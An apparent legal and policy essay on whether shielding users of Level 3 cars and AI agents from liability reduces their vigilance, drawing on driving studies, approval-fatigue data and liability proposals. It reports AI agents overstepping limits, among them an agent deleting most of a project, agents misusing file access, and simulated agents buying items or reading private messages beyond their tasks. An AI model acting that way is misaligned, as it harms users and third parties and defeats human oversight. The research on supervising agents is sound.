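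In the doctoral thesis *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation* (Technical University of Munich), Shi (2024) argues that people often mistake this readiness for a milder form of watching. In psychological terms, it is the ability to respond when something external demands attention, as a loud noise does, and it doesn't require the driver to look for problems. A driver who keeps their eyes closed for a long time may still break the duty, because the car is likely to give part of its warning visually. This interpretation works well for transition demands and burst tyres but poorly for road signs, which make no noise.

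German law also still treats the person who switches the system on as the driver. Someone who looked away as the law allows would have a good defence to a charge of carelessness, but the law doesn't give them a separate immunity like Megan's.

Mercedes-Benz, which makes the Level 3 system Drive Pilot, has publicly accepted responsibility for crashes that the system causes, provided that the driver has met their own duties. The promise is a kind of private liability shield. It may reassure buyers, and it gives the company a reason to make the system safe. But a manufacturer can't guarantee that its customer won't be prosecuted, and it might have had to pay for a defective system under product liability law anyway. The promise also doesn't cover the case in which the driver's attention matters most, when the car has signaled the driver to take over and the driver hasn't responded.

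### What people do with the time

The best evidence on how behaviour changes comes from L3Pilot, a European research project. Its long-term report, *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences*, by Metz, Wörle and colleagues, covers how people's experience of automated driving changes with long use. In one of the project's simulator studies, 30 people made six motorway drives of 30 to 90 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car. The researchers read participants the wording of the German law and told them to use the system as they would in reality, according to *Misuse or abuse of automation?* by Wörle and Metz.

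After the first drive, the researchers asked participants whether they would ever sleep in such a car. The table groups participants by their answers and shows medians.

| | First drive | Sixth drive |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the road, would never sleep | 34% | 20% |
| Time looking at the road, might sleep | 19% | 11% |
| Time on other activities, would never sleep | 62% | 87% |
| Time on other activities, might sleep | 89% | 93% |

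Attention to the road, already low, fell by about two-fifths in both groups. The people allowed to sleep also trusted the system more and felt less need to monitor it. Even the most distracted group of Volvo drivers with Level 2 assistance spent only about a third of their time on things other than driving.

*Two For The Road*, a University of Nottingham study by Large, Harvey and colleagues, recruited 18 pairs of friends, partners or colleagues, one to drive and one to ride beside them. One pair dropped out with simulator sickness. The others made three trips of 20 to 30 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car and could bring whatever they wanted. About 65% of the drivers used a smartphone, some pairs played chess or cards, and one driver slept or rested with closed eyes. But many pairs were content to sit and talk, facing forwards, and often commented on the traffic. Being allowed to look away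 doesn't stop people from looking at the road, especially when they find the alternative boring, as several participants complained.

Shi wanted to observe people in a real vehicle, but Level 3 cars weren't yet available, so she used a van with a second set of controls in the back, where a hidden driver played the part of the automation. In one study, people rode in the van on a German motorway and then listed what they would do if they owned such a vehicle. In another, cameras recorded what people did on a test track. Reading, using a phone and looking outside were common. Looking outside made up 39% of the recorded activities but only 6% of the time. People glanced up often and briefly, which may be enough to notice that traffic has stopped but probably not enough to catch a sudden mistake by the car.

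These studies have limits. A crash in a simulator can't hurt anyone, and the simulated L3Pilot system never made a mistake. A test track is safer than a motorway, and people may behave better when they know they are being filmed. Wörle and Metz wrote in 2023 that ordinary drivers weren't yet using Level 3 systems in daily life, so they had no real-life data. Still, across these studies, people who were allowed to look away did so most of the time, and the L3Pilot drivers looked away more as they got used to the system.

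### Why immunity can't take the credit

The Volvo drivers and the L3Pilot drivers differ in more than their liability, so comparing them can't show by itself that people stop watching when the law stops holding them liable. The table lists the other differences.

| | Can the car manage unwatched? | May the person look away? | Can the person be prosecuted for how the car drives? |
|---|---|---|---|
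| Level 2 car on the road | No | No | Yes |
| Level 3 car in Germany | Yes, in set conditions | Yes, if they stay ready to perceive | Possibly, if they ignore a demand or obvious circumstances |
| Authorised car under the British Act, once in force | Yes, where authorised | Yes | No, until a transition period has run out |
| Level 3 car in a simulator | Yes, in the simulation | Yes | No, but neither can anyone else in the simulator |

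All three answers differ between the first and third rows, and it is sensible to watch a car less when it doesn't need watching.

Participants in the simulator studies gained no immunity by using the automation, since nobody could prosecute them for anything they did in a simulator. The L3Pilot participants also heard that they would be responsible for safety if the car asked them to take over. They still looked away, so permission and a capable car were enough to produce most of the inattention that a critic might blame on a legal shield. Some participants may have been imagining how they would behave under real laws, but they had heard about German law, which is less protective than Britain's.

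The drop between the first drive and the sixth is even harder to attribute to law, because the instructions, the permission and the participants' legal position stayed the same. The most likely explanation is growing familiarity, which works like Ruth's ten good weeks.

Immunity could still have an effect of its own. For example, it might reduce the share of time a driver looks at the road from 20% to 15%, and these studies couldn't detect that. Once Britain authorises its first cars, researchers could compare drivers of the same model in Germany and Britain. Both countries would give similar permission to look away, but British users would have a stronger immunity and no duty to notice obvious circumstances. The comparison would be rough, because the drivers, the roads and the wording of the permission would differ, but it would come closer to isolating the law's effect than any comparison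 of Level 2 with Level 3.

Inattention to the road also matters less here than it would in a Level 2 car. The Act requires the safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If the cars meet that standard, a watchful Megan would have few errors to catch, and some of her interventions might do harm. The Law Commissions recommended safeguards against people grabbing the wheel without thinking. If the cars fall short of the standard, though, users who look away may miss mistakes they could have caught.

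### Ten seconds' notice

Since a Level 3 user may stop monitoring, safety depends heavily on whether they can return to driving in time. If the user doesn't respond to a warning, UN Regulation 157 requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds after the warning before it starts an emergency manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour on roads like motorways. At that speed, a car covers about 170 metres in 10 seconds. A later version allows 130 kilometres an hour, at which a car covers about 360 metres in the same time.

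The Law Commissions found no agreement that 10 seconds is enough time to take over driving. A literature review for the Department for Transport noted that some earlier reviews had judged it adequate, but found no single accepted takeover time. Some people the Commissions consulted doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without much longer notice. Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested that the period should depend on what users typically do, since someone absorbed in a film may need longer than someone eating a sandwich. The Commissions declined to choose a number, and the Act requires only that the period be long enough.

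Shi's thesis helps explain why the answer varies. In a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, she found that people were much slower to take over when they had to put something down first, and when they had been doing a task rather than monitoring the car. Visual tasks caused a moderate delay. In her own test-track experiment, people played Tetris, read and summarised a text, or watched a documentary before the hidden driver handed back control. They took over faster after activities whose mental demands were more like those of driving.

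The finding about putting things down fits one of the Law Commissions' recommendations. They would let users watch a built-in screen that switches off when the car issues a transition demand, but would at first keep the ban on handheld phones. A user holding a phone would have to put it down before taking over the driving.

Drivers can take hold of the wheel quickly and still drive badly. In the first Nottingham drive, people gave a voice command and took over after a 10-second countdown. They kept a steady position for about three seconds and then began to wander. Some strayed as far as 1.5 metres from the middle of the lane, although 0.85 metres was enough to put the edge of the car over the line. Drivers' positions still varied after 10 seconds. Large and colleagues suspect that some drivers were testing the controls or showing their passenger that they were back in charge.

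If real drivers wander like this, Megan would lose the British immunity and become liable for her driving as soon as she took over, just when she was likely to be driving badly. Section 47 protects her from the consequences of what the car did earlier, but not of her own poor steering. A longer transition period would help only if she spent it looking at the road.

### Whether users stay ready to take over

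Answering a transition demand is the only part of supervising the car that Megan is still liable for, so how readily she does it is a better test of the British shield than how often she looks at the road. If the shield worked as intended, she would pay little attention to the traffic but readily take back control when alerted.

On the first drive in the Nottingham study, five of the 17 drivers missed their motorway exit. Two asked for control too late, and three were so absorbed that they never asked. The car had issued no demand, because the drivers were supposed to remember the exit themselves, so the result doesn't test receptivity. Keeping track of the journey is closer to monitoring, and the drivers' failure to do it supports the Law Commissions' refusal to rely on users who haven't had a warning.

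Sleep is a more direct threat to receptivity. Two of the six L3Pilot drives were deliberately monotonous, and one of those began at 6 a.m. after participants had slept at most four hours. Brain activity recordings showed that 14 of the 30 participants fell asleep at least once during these two drives. Wörle and Metz hadn't expected that, because they had told everyone to stay alert enough to take over. In the 6 a.m. drive, 25 of the 86 takeover requests came while the driver was asleep.

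When heavy rain forced a takeover, observers recorded driving errors in 5 of the 13 cases where the person had been asleep and 11 of the 15 where the person had been awake. This doesn't show that sleeping is safe, because the situations weren't critical, the drivers had 15 seconds to take over, and the people who slept most may have been those who wake easily. One participant was a paramedic used to napping on call. In other experiments by the same researchers, people who woke from stable sleep took over considerably worse.

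Some of the sleep was probably involuntary, and the threat of prosecution has little effect on someone who is already asleep. But after the first drive, 17 of the 30 participants said they would sleep at least occasionally if they owned such a car, and 11 of those 17 knew it wasn't allowed. When 22 of the participants were later interviewed face to face, only seven said they would. Several would wait until they had some experience, and one would do it after driving a route many times if "the system never asked me to take over". These participants were deciding in advance whether to sleep, and the law has a better chance of influencing that decision than of preventing an involuntary lapse.

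Most people who ruled out sleeping said it was dangerous or they didn't trust the machine. Only one of the reasons Wörle and Metz quote mentions liability ("I am the one liable when something happens"). A single answer proves little, and people don't always know why they behave as they do, but the responses suggest that most of these drivers thought of the risk of a crash before they thought of legal liability.

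The evidence on the effect of practice is mixed. Researchers found no change in how people reacted to takeover requests over the six L3Pilot drives, although attention to the road fell. In an earlier Nottingham study, people made simulated commutes on five weekdays and took longer to respond with each visit. The Nottingham result is more worrying for a liability shield that depends on drivers staying receptive, because a commuter would make hundreds of such trips.

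The Law Commissions recommended that sleeping should at first be an offence in itself. Otherwise, Megan could sleep through a hundred trips and face no penalty unless she missed a transition demand. Such remote penalties seem to do little to keep Level 2 drivers attentive. An offence of sleeping would apply on every trip, and an eye-tracking camera could wake her before any demand arrived.

Some of the Nottingham passengers enforced a rule like that themselves. One told the driver, "Even though I can sleep, you can't!" Others were happy for the driver to doze, and a few pairs took turns resting.

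## How closely people supervise AI agents today

The people in the driving simulators were imagining a car they might own one day, but millions of people already use AI agents on real files and accounts, and very few of them have a liability shield. How closely they check their agents now is the baseline for judging a shield's effect, because a shield can only remove checking that people actually do.

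Most of the evidence concerns programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through the company's public interface for developers. Programmers are an imperfect guide to Ruth because they can often test an agent's work by running it, and many have an employer who would pay for the damage, so they answer to a manager more than to a court.

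### Four ways to supervise an agent

Ruth approves her agent's riskier actions one by one. She could also set rules in advance, such as forbidding it to email strangers, or watch it work and interrupt when it goes wrong, or review the result after it finishes. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they supervise agents. In the survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works, 52% check the result afterwards, 51% set limits beforehand, and 40% let the agent run with little active monitoring. People could choose several answers, since someone may watch one task closely and leave another alone.

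Ruth only has to set a rule once, and it then works while she is busy with a bicycle. Watching the agent takes the sustained attention that pilots and drivers found so hard. An approval prompt is easier because the agent stops and waits, but it interrupts whatever else she is doing. Reviewing the agent's work afterwards lets her choose when to do it, but by then forty shops have read the email.

Among practitioners who answered questions about permission requests, about 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Records of what users do suggest that the 48% figure is too high.

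### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before each action, but users could switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, which looks like automation complacency.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping. Anthropic's explanation is that new users stop mistakes at the approval prompt and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have shifted their vigilance to where it is more useful rather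 than reduced it.

The same figures are also consistent with weaker supervision. Someone who has switched off the prompts can only stop a mistake by interrupting, so interruptions should rise even if that person catches fewer mistakes overall. Interruptions are also rare compared with the checks they replace. In other Anthropic data, each user message sets off about ten actions on average, so interrupting 9% of turns means roughly one interruption for every 110 actions. Not all interruptions are attempts to prevent harm, either. People interrupted most often to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

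People whose agents performed badly may also have quit long before their 750th session, so those who remain may have good reason to trust their agents. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks too, which people interrupt more often regardless of experience.

The share of agents' mistakes that users catch would settle whether users have become less vigilant, but usage records don't show it, because nobody knows how many mistakes went unnoticed. A fall in interventions isn't enough to prove neglect. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so there was probably less to correct.

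### What approval fatigue does to the catch rate

Approval fatigue is the inattention that constant requests cause. The evidence for it has become much stronger since August 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

That figure alone proves little, since a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which is more revealing. A plan is one substantial decision, while permission prompts come in dozens or hundreds. People seem quite willing to disagree with an agent when it gives them something worth reviewing.

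Anthropic also measured how often people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

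Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was making the case for auto mode, in which an automated reviewer replaces most prompts. The reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they couldn't lose their own files and nobody would sue them, so they were more like shielded users than liable ones. If the moral hazard view is right, people working on their own projects would catch more than 13.6%.

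The fall from 17% to 5% is stronger evidence for the attention view, because the testers had equally little at stake at the fifth and fiftieth prompts. Some of the fall may be due to differences between testers, since those who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. On 14 August 2026, auto mode began rolling out as the default for new sessions on individual and team plans.

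This change complicates the case for or against a shield. In the worked example for the checking rule, a review was worth $1.40 to a fully liable user. If an automated reviewer has already removed 89% of the errors, the same review is worth about 15 cents, too little to justify spending a dollar's worth of time on it. If a legislature had passed a shield in the same month, critics might have blamed the shield for a drop in checking that the software had caused.

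The automated reviewer might not have helped Ruth, though. It targets commands that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It did well against obviously dangerous commands, but a polite accusation about brake pads is harder to recognise as dangerous.

### Why people who wrote their own rules approved more

Setting rules in advance seems like a good way to reduce approval fatigue. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach in August 2026 on 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and posting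 publicly that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused each action individually. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven excessive ones. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

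| | Approved every action | Automated review first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Excessive actions that went ahead, with or without a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

The third group set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left those decisions to be made during the day instead of in advance. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Rules set to "allow" let through only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

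Yan accepts that the experiment can't identify why this group approved more. Part of the difference arises because anyone who wrote "never" for private information had already blocked the requests they were most likely to refuse, leaving prompts they were readier to approve. But even counting those automatic refusals, as the last row of the table does, excessive actions went ahead 20 percentage points more often than in the first group. Fatigue doesn't explain the difference well either, because the first group saw far more prompts and approved less.

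My best guess is that writing an "ask" rule already felt cautious to participants. Someone who has told an agent to ask before spending money may take the question as proof that the safeguard is working, and feel less need to refuse. The rule-writers felt about as much in control as everyone else, though they blocked less often. Recruitment may also partly explain the result, because Yan added participants late in the study and assigned them all to this group. After correction for multiple comparisons, the group's lower rate of blocking was statistically reliable only when compared with the people who approved every action.

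Approving a request in this experiment wasn't always a mistake, and nobody could lose money or privacy by doing so. In the first group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Still, the pattern resembles Ruth's story. Her limit of five recipients was an "ask" rule, which worked as she intended until she tapped "approve", whereas a "never" rule would have stopped the warning.

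### Why people stop checking

Two studies from October 2026 asked users how they supervise agents. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 32% said they watch an agent less once it has proved reliable. Deadlines can also make people less careful. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something recalled deciding, "I'm not going to read anything." Even users who want to follow an agent's reasoning can struggle to keep up, and 42% sometimes skip it because of its length, tiredness or lack of time.

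People are more careful in some situations. About 77% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 31% are more careful at work than on personal projects. The second finding seems to conflict with a simple version of the moral hazard view, which would predict less care at work because an employer usually pays for damage there, while a programmer bears the loss of a personal project alone. People may be more careful at work because the stakes are higher, or because they expect a colleague to ask what happened, as in the accountability experiments.

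Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some deliberately stopped checking when a task seemed unimportant, and one called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realized only afterwards that they had stopped checking, including one who had been accepting an AI system's answers until it cited an article that didn't exist.

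The researchers then gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the checks provided. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%).

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, but this was often something like rerunning the supplied example, which couldn't have exposed the defect. In 35 cases their checks produced evidence of the defect, and in five of those they failed to see what the evidence meant. Participants gave a confidence rating for 43 of the defects they missed, and for 34 of those the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5.

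Liability for missed errors gives people a reason to check, but it doesn't show them where to look, and people who feel sure they have finished have no reason to continue. Skill also mattered, as advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI systems erodes the skills that supervision needs. If so, people could catch a smaller share of errors even if they try as hard as ever. The logs would also be misleading in court, because they would show some effort in nearly every case, including most of the failures.

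Visible mistakes made participants more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the result is no more than suggestive. If it holds, one obvious failure would not keep Ruth careful through another ten good weeks.

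No participant quoted in either study mentions legal liability. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues came closest, worrying about letting something else act for us and still "being responsible for our actions", but that could be a moral worry as much as a legal one. After the programming tasks, the same researchers asked what might follow from relying on an agent without examining its work, and the concerns they report are about learning and independent thinking. This is weak evidence about whether liability motivates people to check, because neither study set out to ask about the law and programmers rarely face lawsuits over their code. But if fear of a legal claim were one of people's main reasons for checking, somebody would probably have mentioned it.

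### When users approve everything in advance

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 were confirmed incidents, and the rest were demonstrated attacks or flaws with no known damage. Automatic approval was one of the causes in 80 of the 290 reports. In 31, the user received an approval request, but it was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

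The 80 reports don't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than clicking through prompts. They make up 28% of the total, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without permission checks, so a similar share could appear even if the mode made no difference. The two figures also cover different products and periods, and public reports leave out the sessions that went well. Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for more often in manually approved sessions (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). But users chose their mode and the flagged sessions weren't a random sample, so the difference may not be due to the mode.

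The reports are more useful as evidence about incentives. One person turned off an agent's protection against deleting files so that it could clear up duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Others lost entire drives or personal documents with no backup. Someone who loses their own irreplaceable files bears the whole loss (b = 1 in the checking rule), whatever the law says about harm to outsiders. Some people in that position still let the agent act without asking, even though, like the drivers who looked away at 60 miles an hour, they had a strong reason to be careful. The reports don't show how many others kept checking because they feared the same loss.

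### How supervising an agent differs from supervising a car

Level 2 driving is the best-documented case of people supervising a machine while being fully liable. But an AI agent's mistakes differ from a car's, in ways that change the effect liability can have.

A driver who misses a stopped lorry finds out within seconds, but a user may notice an agent's harm late or never. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, later in 10% and not at all in 8%. The true share of unnoticed harm must be larger, because people don't report what they haven't noticed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of 73 experienced users, found that the failures people considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Harm that is hard to notice makes liability less effective at keeping users checking, because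 victims who never trace a loss to an agent won't sue. If the two shops had stopped ordering without giving a reason, neither Ruth nor the wholesaler would have known why. An agent's log slightly strengthens the effect of liability, because it makes a user's approval easier to prove than a driver's glance away from the road.

Agents' speed also makes liability less effective at keeping users vigilant, at least while the agent is running. Claude Code writes an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take about ten minutes to read at an ordinary pace, but the median turn lasts around 45 seconds. Few users would read all of that for any penalty they are likely to face. The threat of a claim is still more likely to change what someone does at an approval prompt than at the wheel of a car, because the agent can wait. A driver has a second or two to react to a stopped lorry, whereas Ruth could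 have left the draft until the shop closed.

Many of an agent's mistakes hurt its own user, just as a car's mistakes hurt its driver, and liability to others gives the user no further reason to prevent them. But a collision usually endangers the driver and other people at once, so a driver who watches the road for selfish reasons protects everybody. Ruth's interest in checking her orders does nothing to protect the wholesaler from a false accusation. Liability may be her only financial reason to prevent the accusation. It could therefore do more to keep her checking than it does for a driver, and shielding her from it could do more damage.

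Finally, people can undo some of what agents do, whereas they can't undo a crash. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, where the outcome was known, 31% of the harm was easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% was at least partly permanent. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its developer interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If users needed to examine only those, an agent that took 1,000 actions would require about eight careful decisions. Liability is better suited to keeping users careful over eight decisions than over a thousand, and users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they can still make such decisions properly. Reviewing only irreversible actions would help Ruth less, because her agent spends much of its time writing to suppliers and so takes such actions far more often than a coding agent does.

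None of the studies described here varied the user's liability. The people in Anthropic's usage records were never shielded from liability, while its paid testers and the participants in the two laboratory studies could not have been sued for anything their agents did. The 13.6% catch rate therefore can't show how many dangerous commands users would stop if they could be sued, so the main question remains open.

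## Designing a shield and testing its effect

A legislature may have to vote on a shield before anyone has measured how much more often users catch mistakes when they are liable. It can first ask whether outsiders' safety depends on the user's checking at all. When Ruth's agent reorders inner tubes, a mistake harms only her, so a shield against outsiders' claims gives her no reason to check less. Britain applies a similar test to self-driving cars, which the government may authorise only if they can drive safely with nobody watching. If an agent met that standard for some kind of action, shielding its users would put outsiders at little extra risk, even if the users checked less.

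Ruth's agent didn't meet that standard for warnings to other businesses. Only Ruth could check the draft before it reached the wholesaler, so it matters whether she could have caught the mistake. She probably could have, because the agent would have waited all day for her answer and she could have phoned the manufacturer.

An employee in charge of thirty agents is in a different position. Tomašev and colleagues borrow *span of control* from management theory, where it means the number of workers one manager can handle. They think it is crucial to find out how many agents an expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue. Past that number, liability holds the employee responsible for checks they can't do, while a shield leaves nobody checking on outsiders' behalf. The law would do better to target the firm's decision to run thirty agents with one supervisor. A shield can exclude that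 decision, so the firm remains liable for it, much as British law still punishes people who engage automated driving in an obviously dangerous car.

### Blaming the person with the least control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names the unfairness that shields are meant to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

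One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had tolerated a recurring filter problem for weeks and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. The presidential commission recognised problems throughout the plant but concluded that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that they were blamed instead of the designers and managers who had left them with bad information.

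An approval screen can create the same arrangement. A provider can easily add an "approve" button to every step and then blame the user who clicked it if something goes wrong.

The usual reply is that liability may be the last reason a user has to check. If a shield removes it, the wholesaler bears the loss, though it had even less control than Ruth. This reply fits Ruth, who had an accurate copy of the draft and didn't open it, better than it fits the operators, who had misleading readings. Elish's argument therefore supports relief for the employee with thirty agents much more than for Ruth. It also supports making the provider liable as well as the user more than it supports releasing the user from liability.

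### Five ways to divide the liability

Leaving users fully liable requires no new statute and preserves whatever vigilance liability now produces. Herbosch adds that an imperfect tool can still be valuable when used properly, and that its developer might never release it if required to pay whenever a user ignored its known limits. But some users couldn't pay damages, and in De Chiara and colleagues' model, developers underinvest in accuracy when only users are liable.

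Immunity conditional on reasonable supervision preserves the user's legal reason to check, provided that the statute defines reasonable supervision well.

Immunity could also last until the agent gives a clear warning. In Britain, the user of a self-driving car has this kind of immunity until a transition demand runs out. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) suggests that an agent's prompts could likewise return responsibility to a user who is able to step in. This would concentrate liability on a few decisions, which Claude Code users seem to handle better than a stream of prompts.

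Providers write the warnings, so if each warning moved liability to the user, they would have reason to warn about everything. Ruth would be tapping through hundreds of prompts, with full liability for each. The statute would have to limit what may trigger a warning and make the agent wait for an answer. The trigger couldn't depend on the agent's own doubts, because Ruth's agent had wrongly concluded that the pads were counterfeit. The type of action would be a better trigger, and Tomašev and colleagues want stricter "liability firebreaks" for irreversible actions.

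A shield meant to save small firms from ruin could still leave users with part of the loss. If Ruth owed a percentage of the loss, rather than at most $2,500, she would have the most reason to be careful with the messages that could do the most harm. At 30%, by the earlier figures for the checking rule, a review would be worth $9.45 to her for a message that could do $9,000 of harm and $94.50 for one that could do $90,000. But 30% of $90,000 is $27,000, which could close the shop, so she would need insurance.

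The *loss of chance* rule from medical law could be used to set the percentage. When it is unclear whether a doctor's carelessness changed the outcome, courts may award the total harm multiplied by the probability that it did. Herbosch suggests applying this rule to AI. Applied to supervision, it would make a user who skipped a review pay in proportion to the chance that a proper review would have caught the error. If careful reviewers catch 60% of false accusations like the one Ruth approved, she owes $5,400. If they catch only 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's paid testers, she owes $1,224.

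Ruth would then owe damages in proportion to the chance that checking would have caught the error, which answers much of Elish's objection. But the wholesaler would recover only part of its loss from her, and the court would need a credible estimate of how often checking catches this kind of error.

The remaining option is to move liability to the developer or provider. For Herbosch, the developer is generally the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm most cheaply, because it controls the training, design and safeguards. It can also spread the cost across its customers through prices. However, a user who can pass on all the liability has less reason to check the AI's actions.

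Interface would shift liability gradually from users to developers as users have less control over the agent. Users would bear most of it at the lowest two of five levels of autonomy. Such a scale should depend on how much control the product offers. If it depended on how much control the user exercises, it would reward users for not supervising, as Yao's contractor analogy could.

### Developer liability proposals in the United States and Europe

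Making developers liable doesn't necessarily free users. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act) would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. On 4 December 2026 it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In the sponsors' announcement of 19 November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs emphasises civil penalties and describes the proposal as a floor that lets states adopt stronger protections.

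A case like Ruth's would test the meaning of "unintended", because the developer could argue that the warning became an intended action when she approved it. If courts agreed, approval buttons would protect developers from liability, and developers would have a reason to add more of them.

Other American proposals divide the liability differently. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would put a duty of care on deployers as well as developers, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. A shop that uses an agent might count as a deployer. The RISE Act, a Senate bill described by VentureBeat, is nearly the reverse of Ruth's statute. It would protect developers from lawsuits if they published details such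 as their system's training data and known failures, but doctors and lawyers who used the system would stay liable to their clients.

A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. It would also allow *joint and several liability*, under which an injured party can collect the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. The wholesaler would probably pursue the developer, which has more money than Ruth. She would then be nearly shielded in practice, unless the developer could recover a share from her.

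The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is further along. The EU adopted it in October 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date and treats software as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, but it doesn't cover a company's lost orders. A European legislature that copied Ruth's statute therefore couldn't rely on the directive to compensate the wholesaler.

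A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims prove fault. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 but announced its withdrawal in February 2025 because it foresaw no agreement. The directive might not have helped the wholesaler much. According to *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025), its preamble suggested that it didn't cover harm caused by a person who had acted on an AI system's advice, because victims can trace such harm to that person. Mayrhofer objects that victims can usually trace the harm easily but struggle to show that the person, or the firm behind them, broke a duty of care. The debate has since revived, and in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the case for a new European approach with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament.

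### Defining reasonable supervision

German courts expect people to take precautions that are "possible" and "reasonable". Mayrhofer uses these two tests to work out what a firm must do when its staff can accept or reject an AI system's output.

In one experiment on automation bias that Mayrhofer discusses, physicians diagnosed correctly about 77% of the time unaided and about 55% of the time after wrong AI advice. They seemed to ignore wrong advice more often if they had already formed a view. In another experiment, people who matched lines by length were right in 98% of tasks without advice, but followed wrong AI advice in 27%. They followed it less when a second AI system gave the right answer, or when they believed the task was important. Mayrhofer concludes that firms can ask staff to write down their own opinion first, give them advice from more than one system, train them to question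 both themselves and the system, and explain what is at stake.

A written opinion given before seeing the agent's answer is harder to fake than a click. Before revealing the agent's conclusion, the approval screen could show Ruth the photograph of the box and ask her whether the pads were genuine and how she knew. She could still type nonsense, but a court could read what she wrote.

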